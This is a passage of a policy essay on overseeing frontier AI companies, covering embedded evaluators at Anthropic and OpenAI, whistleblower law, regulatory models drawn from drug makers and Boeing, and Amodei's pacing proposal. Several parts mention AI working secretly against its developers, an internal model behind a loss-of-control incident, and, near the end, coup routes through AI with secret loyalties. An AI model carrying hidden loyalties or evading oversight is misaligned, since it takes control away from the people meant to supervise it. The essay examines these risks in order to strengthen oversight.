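Korbak might have a stronger claim based on the warnings he gave inside the company. Because he worked on safety, SB 53 could cover him if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic danger and told somebody with the authority to investigate. A court might find declining monitorability too remote from any particular disaster. The letter does not allege that OpenAI broke a law, which would have been a simpler basis for a claim. But if Korbak could show that his warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. To do that,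 it would almost certainly have to tell the court what the undisclosed breach was.

This gap is serious because an evaluator invited into a company learns much of what matters from its employees, who may have no legal protection if they tell the evaluator too much.

### What evaluators may see at Anthropic

On 15 October, a week after the researchers published their letter, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These embedded evaluators work inside the company on its equipment. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval.

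Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, though METR's position is somewhat weaker because a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave.

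METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and still need permission to publish.

Anthropic told its staff not to share model architectures with METR because of the risk of leaks. OpenAI's researchers had wanted a cross-company agreement on architectures. METR could still notice that a model's written reasoning had become less informative, but it might not learn that a design change was responsible, or that Anthropic was planning one. Even Anthropic, the more open of the two companies, therefore withholds the information that an agreement on opaque designs would need.

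### What stays closed at OpenAI

OpenAI had started to set conditions for outside assessors before the dismissals. In September it published the areas it wanted them to test and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is normal in computer security, where announcing a flaw early can help attackers. Balesni later recalled that in his last week at OpenAI, auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access that fell far short of what Altman had promised.

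On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to oversight.

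The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose conditions are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Much like that of internal risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
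| Conversations with staff | Encouraged | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else | Approved researchers |
| Publication | No prior approval; limited redactions | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on models used only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a major restriction, since an internal model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Under these terms, Transluce could find a similar problem in a similar model and be unable to tell the public.

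Transluce will, however, give the board's Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, and it can take disputes about access directly to the committee. The directors would then hear from someone other than management, though management still decides what Transluce sees.

Apollo's rules on conversations are more worrying in light of the dismissals. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm a statement. These rules guard against gossip and honest mistakes, but they make it almost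 impossible for a worried employee to speak in confidence, a few weeks after OpenAI fired people over their contacts with outsiders.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. Employees do much of their arguing there, and an assessor without access would have trouble finding a warning like the one in late May. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. All three dismissed researchers saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

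OpenAI replied that no standard yet exists for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, and Transluce plans a longer review with broader access in early 2027. OpenAI's caution is partly justified, because METR's staff now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI's managers would be negligent to ignore what information might pass between the two companies. That risk calls for restrictions on technical secrets and on evaluators moving between companies, but it doesn't explain why an assessor should need OpenAI's involvement to hear that a safety test was rushed.

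California may be able to demand more information from OpenAI than the assessors can. The state sued the company in mid-November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but if the case survives, Bonta's lawyers can ask for the company's Slack messages and question under oath Korbak, Balesni, Wang and the people who fired them.

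## How regulators can act on a divided company

California's lawsuit may eventually force OpenAI's staff to explain why they let the July tests go on, but a regulator trying to prevent an incident needs that explanation while somebody can still change the decision. Often only a few employees who are arguing with their managers could give it. Criminologists and lawyers studied the same problem in drug factories and coal mines decades ago, and many current proposals for AI companies resemble the ones they made.

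### A company's own inspectors

Companies can be much better at inspecting themselves than governments are. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite 1982), which drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives, describes an American drug company's plant in Australia. Headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew about it beforehand. Company inspectors could also use methods the government had no legal authority to use. For example, one quality manager suspected that his laboratory would record weak samples as full strength, so he slipped some in to see whether anyone would report them.

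But a company that can find its faults may not want to fix them. Braithwaite thought voluntary programmes stopped violations that cost the company money or were neutral, while managers commonly ignored more expensive advice. He proposed enforced self-regulation instead:

1. The government makes each company write its own safety rules, which must meet a legal minimum.
2. An agency approves the rules or sends them back, after citizens' groups have had a chance to comment.
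3. The company pays for an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough enough.
4. If management overrules the group, its director must tell the agency. A director who stays silent is criminally liable.

The group's routine reports stay confidential, because inspectors write less frankly when they expect officials to read their notes. American drug companies had already persuaded the Food and Drug Administration of this. Braithwaite would let a company keep the reports confidential only while it followed the group's advice.

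Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 requires the large ones to follow them. But no agency has to approve the frameworks, which is why Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without an agency's approval. Companies also don't have to tell an official when a chief executive overrules the safety staff. Braithwaite mentioned a weaker option in which the compliance group reports such cases to outside directors, a role roughly like that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

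A regulator may also become too friendly with the company. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposes giving a public-interest group three rights: to see everything the regulator sees, to take part in its negotiations with the company, and to sue the company if the regulator won't. Other groups could compete for the role, in case the company won over the group that held it. No outside body has all of these rights at an AI company. METR sees a great deal at Anthropic, but it takes no part in negotiations with a regulator and has no special right to sue.

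Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, extended this idea in *The Open Corporation* (2002). She thought regulators should judge how well a company regulates itself, including whether it finds its own failures, learns from them and lets employees and outsiders challenge it. In OpenAI's case, such a regulator would ask why nobody stopped the test in response to a correct security alert on 27 June. Under this approach, companies may get good at documenting procedures that nobody uses.

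### Boeing's deputies

American aviation has tried something close to this on a large scale, with bad results. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it deputises some of the manufacturers' employees to do it. The FAA used to appoint Boeing's deputies itself, and they answered to FAA engineers. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. By the late 2010s, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised roughly 1,500 deputies.

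The deputies acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and promoted them. In 2016 Boeing surveyed them, and the House transportation committee later published the results. Of those who answered, 39 percent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent were worried about what would happen if they reported it. Unhappy deputies may have been more likely to answer, but even half these rates would be alarming.

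In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House committee found that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when this software activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several deputies knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing had told the FAA. The FAA was divided too. The committee heard from FAA engineers whose managers had overruled them in Boeing's favour.

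In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each deputy that Boeing selects and to assign advisers whom the deputies can talk to directly. Congress also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees and allowed the FAA to fine supervisors personally for interfering with a deputy's work. Until then, the FAA had mostly been able to act only against the company. In August 2020, for example, it proposed fining Boeing about $1.25 million, a trivial sum for the company, because managers had put pressure on deputies at a plant in South Carolina.

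In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised how the deputies were managed and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide layoffs.

Boeing's case is a warning against letting a company choose and manage the people who check it, more than against using insiders. The FAA could not have replaced 1,500 engineers who knew the aircraft. It could also keep an airliner from carrying passengers by withholding its certificate. No American agency routinely has such a power over AI models, so a deputy at an AI company who refused to approve a model would have no certificate to withhold.

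### Whom each instrument helps

Making one executive legally responsible for a model's safety mainly strengthens that executive's position in the company, because she can tell an impatient colleague that she won't risk prosecution. Britain has had such a rule for senior bankers since 2016. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Having a named officer would at least settle who at OpenAI ordered the pauses of 2026, which outsiders still don't know.

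The rule fails if the officer has the title but no power to stop anything, or if colleagues deliberately withhold information that she would have to act on. Blame can also fall on a junior employee. After the 737 MAX crashes, federal prosecutors charged only one person, a former technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

Internal audit is most useful to directors, because it gives them a source of information other than the managers they supervise. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the White House accord calls for signatories to have an internal team of this kind. But auditors tend to check whether people followed the procedure, and a dangerous model can pass even when everyone did. OpenAI, for example, had a written safety argument for the training run that reached the internet in September.

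Companies can also write documents just to satisfy auditors. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 but works from a separate policy. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

A duty to report overruled safety advice would help safety researchers most. In the earlier release example, the commercial executives put the expected penalty at 30 and the testers at 90. The executives could still release the model under this rule, but the regulator would learn of the higher estimate at once. The executives' own estimate should then rise, because a company that ignored a warning on file with the regulator can expect a harsher penalty. The agency would also have little to review, since companies would report only disagreements.

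Managers would try to avoid formally overruling anyone. They could ask for softer wording, or offer the head of safety more computing power in exchange for dropping an objection. At OpenAI, the safety teams now report to a vice president who also runs research, so she can settle a dispute without it counting as management overruling safety. The reporting duty would therefore have to cover the testers' original written recommendation, whatever their department decided. Staff might also object to everything to protect themselves, which would leave the agency with more reports than it could handle.

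Most of these rules matter little if they apply only at release, because companies use their strongest models internally first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed that each company set up an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about internal use, and a technical team to enforce them. Staff would get different levels of access according to need, and government agencies would receive documentation before internal use began. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, co-wrote the paper.

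An internal deployment board would give safety and security staff a say months earlier than a launch review does, but few people in the company would support it. A delayed launch mainly hurts the sales side, while a delay to internal use keeps a powerful tool from researchers, including safety researchers who want it for their own work. If the leadership appoints the board's members, as it does with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the members will feel pressure from above and from colleagues not to delay.

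Disclosure of how a company uses its own models internally mainly helps officials, though directors and safety teams may also learn things they had not been told. Under SB 53, developers must send California quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are asked to report how a model has been used to develop other models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither the law nor the code specifies what a company must reveal. They suggest asking companies how long models work without human steering, who may use them, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. Regulators would get the sensitive details, and the public would get a summary.

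Disclosure would still rely on the company to report on itself. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company could not have disclosed because it did not know about them. Disclosure can also backfire. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals that it has moved a large amount of computing power to internal use, its competitors may speed up their own automated research.

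Outside inspectors can find what a company has missed. They also strengthen employees who have something to tell them, if those employees may speak freely, as at Anthropic. The usual worry is that inspectors aren't independent of the companies they inspect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, points out that METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic co-founded, and that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR takes no money from AI companies, and its connection to Karnofsky doesn't prove bias. But an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from Anthropic has an obvious reason to avoid offending it.

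In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private certifiers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Competition might keep the certifiers efficient, but it might also make them lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could switch to a more generous agency. Ball includes safeguards against this, such as government supervision of the certifiers. Another safeguard could be to give a public-interest group the right to read the certifier's files, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme.

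### Orders to the whole company

The alternative is to give the company an order and let it sort out its own disagreements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for a federal law that mostly works this way. The law would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release. Every frontier company would also have to admit embedded evaluators.

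Amodei also wants to limit the speed of AI development, though he opposes a full pause. Under his proposal, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block models whose abilities had passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he did not suggest what the thresholds should be.

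The waiting period would apply to the whole company but would favor its safety researchers. Amodei makes an exception for safety work, so for two or three months only safety researchers could use the best model for research on the next frontier models. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would give them this advantage half the time. Capability researchers would then have an incentive to relabel their projects as safety work, and the label would often be defensible because the two kinds of work overlap. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait of its own, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

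David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the plan's fixed costs, especially with a single family of models, but that businesses making many small custom models can't. A fixed cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 10 percent for one that takes in $500 million. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies his theory to Amodei's earlier essay on pacing.

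Amodei's exemption for smaller companies answers much of this as long as it stays in place, but Ball explains how it could erode. A threshold based on a model's characteristics covers more and more companies as the technology spreads, because frontier capabilities become ordinary within a year. Ball would instead regulate the company, including its internal models and research practices. An exemption would also mean that a challenger's costs rose suddenly when it reached the frontier, which would benefit the companies already there. That is a real drawback, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary, and Amodei could be right about the danger even if he were acting out of self-interest.

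Others find Anthropic's CEO too timid. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Enforcement is the harder problem. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear explosions because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance, and The New Indian Express argues that AI improving itself is similarly invisible. From outside, a data centre that is training the next AI model looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. An agency that imposed Amodei's speed limit would have to rely on logs, embedded evaluators and employees willing to report a breach. A regulator therefore needs allies inside a company to enforce orders that apply to all of it. At a company like xAI, however, a regulator may find few allies to strengthen and has to fall back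 on orders.

### Weak points of relying on insiders

A company that has to listen to its safety staff will choose them more carefully. It can hire people who share the leadership's optimism and let the others leave over time, without punishing anyone for a report. The FAA guards against this by approving each deputy. An AI regulator could also require a company to notify it before dismissing the head of its compliance group.

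Amodei says hiring pushes in the other direction. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise the practices to fit in at Anthropic.

Allies can also be captured after they are hired. Braithwaite admitted that regulators might make cosy agreements with individual companies, but federal officials had told him about miners whose protests forced the government to withdraw its approval of a roof-support plan. Those miners had to work under the roof, whereas AI researchers are no more exposed to a catastrophe than anyone else, and many own stock that a delay would hurt, so they are less dependable guardians. For some dangers, such as coal dust, Braithwaite wanted a national limit that no company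 could negotiate. AI help with biological weapons seems a good candidate for a similar limit.

A company can bypass a regulator's inside allies more directly by keeping secrets from them. Suppose each person on a dangerous project has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. With ten people, it is about 18 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because colleagues encourage or discourage one another, but a company can still hide a project much more easily by telling fewer people. Frontier developers may restrict information further after the leak inquiry at OpenAI. A regulator could require that a minimum number of people outside the project have full access to it.

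If safety staff could veto releases, a few hundred unelected, well-paid people, mostly in California, would be making choices for everyone. Enforced self-regulation partly avoids this, because the staff only alert an official, who decides. Public opinion seems to favour strict officials. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. These figures show support for rules in general, not for any particular researcher's judgment about a model.

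The mandate is contested because the president was elected too, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, where it usually takes 60 votes to pass a bill and 67 to override a veto. States could act sooner unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and displaces their laws. However, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one of the act's sponsors has published an explanation under which more protective state laws would survive.

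### When AI does the research

All of these instruments work better when the company needs its staff, and AI is taking over part of their work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Code is only part of research, so a more useful figure is the company's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is rough because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

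In the release inequality introduced earlier, staff can stop a release only if the chance p that key people leave is greater than (V − H)/L. With V = 100, H = 30 and L = 200, p has to exceed 0.35. If AI can do much of the departing researchers' work, the company loses less when they leave, so L falls. If L falls to 80, p has to exceed 0.875. To bring the threshold back to 0.35, regulators would have to raise the expected outside penalty H from 30 to 72.

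Automation may not weaken every researcher equally. People who direct thousands of AI agents could become harder to replace, at least for a while, and most of Anthropic's research was still not led by AI in August. But fewer people would then have leverage, and a chief executive can satisfy twenty people more easily than two thousand. The change also comes at a time when many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones, according to Axios reporting repeated by Ya Libnan.

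Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took this reasoning to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, who have sometimes refused. If AI systems can do their work instead, a small group, such as military leaders, political leaders or the executives of an AI company, could seize power without them.

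They describe three routes to a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might then pass it on to the models it helps to create. Or, if a company automated its research and moved far ahead of everyone else, a few people could have sole access to abilities useful in a coup, such as planning, hacking and weapons design. Charnock and colleagues cite their work as a reason for outside oversight of internal models.

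The argument depends on some strong assumptions. A coup has to succeed in the physical world, where people still control most weapons. The company would also need a long lead over its rivals, whose models could otherwise help expose and resist the attempt. In late 2026, several developers were close together at the frontier. Even without a coup, an executive with a loyal AI workforce could undermine oversight by hiding a training run or misleading an auditor without asking any employee to lie.

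Employees cannot report what they took no part in, so the usual whistleblower protections would not help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking models for secret loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. They also want rules that stop AI systems from helping anyone, including their developer's leaders, take power illegally. A regulator could also require the company to log every use of its strongest models and let outside inspectors read the logs, so that someone who doesn't depend on the chief executive can see what he asks the models to do.
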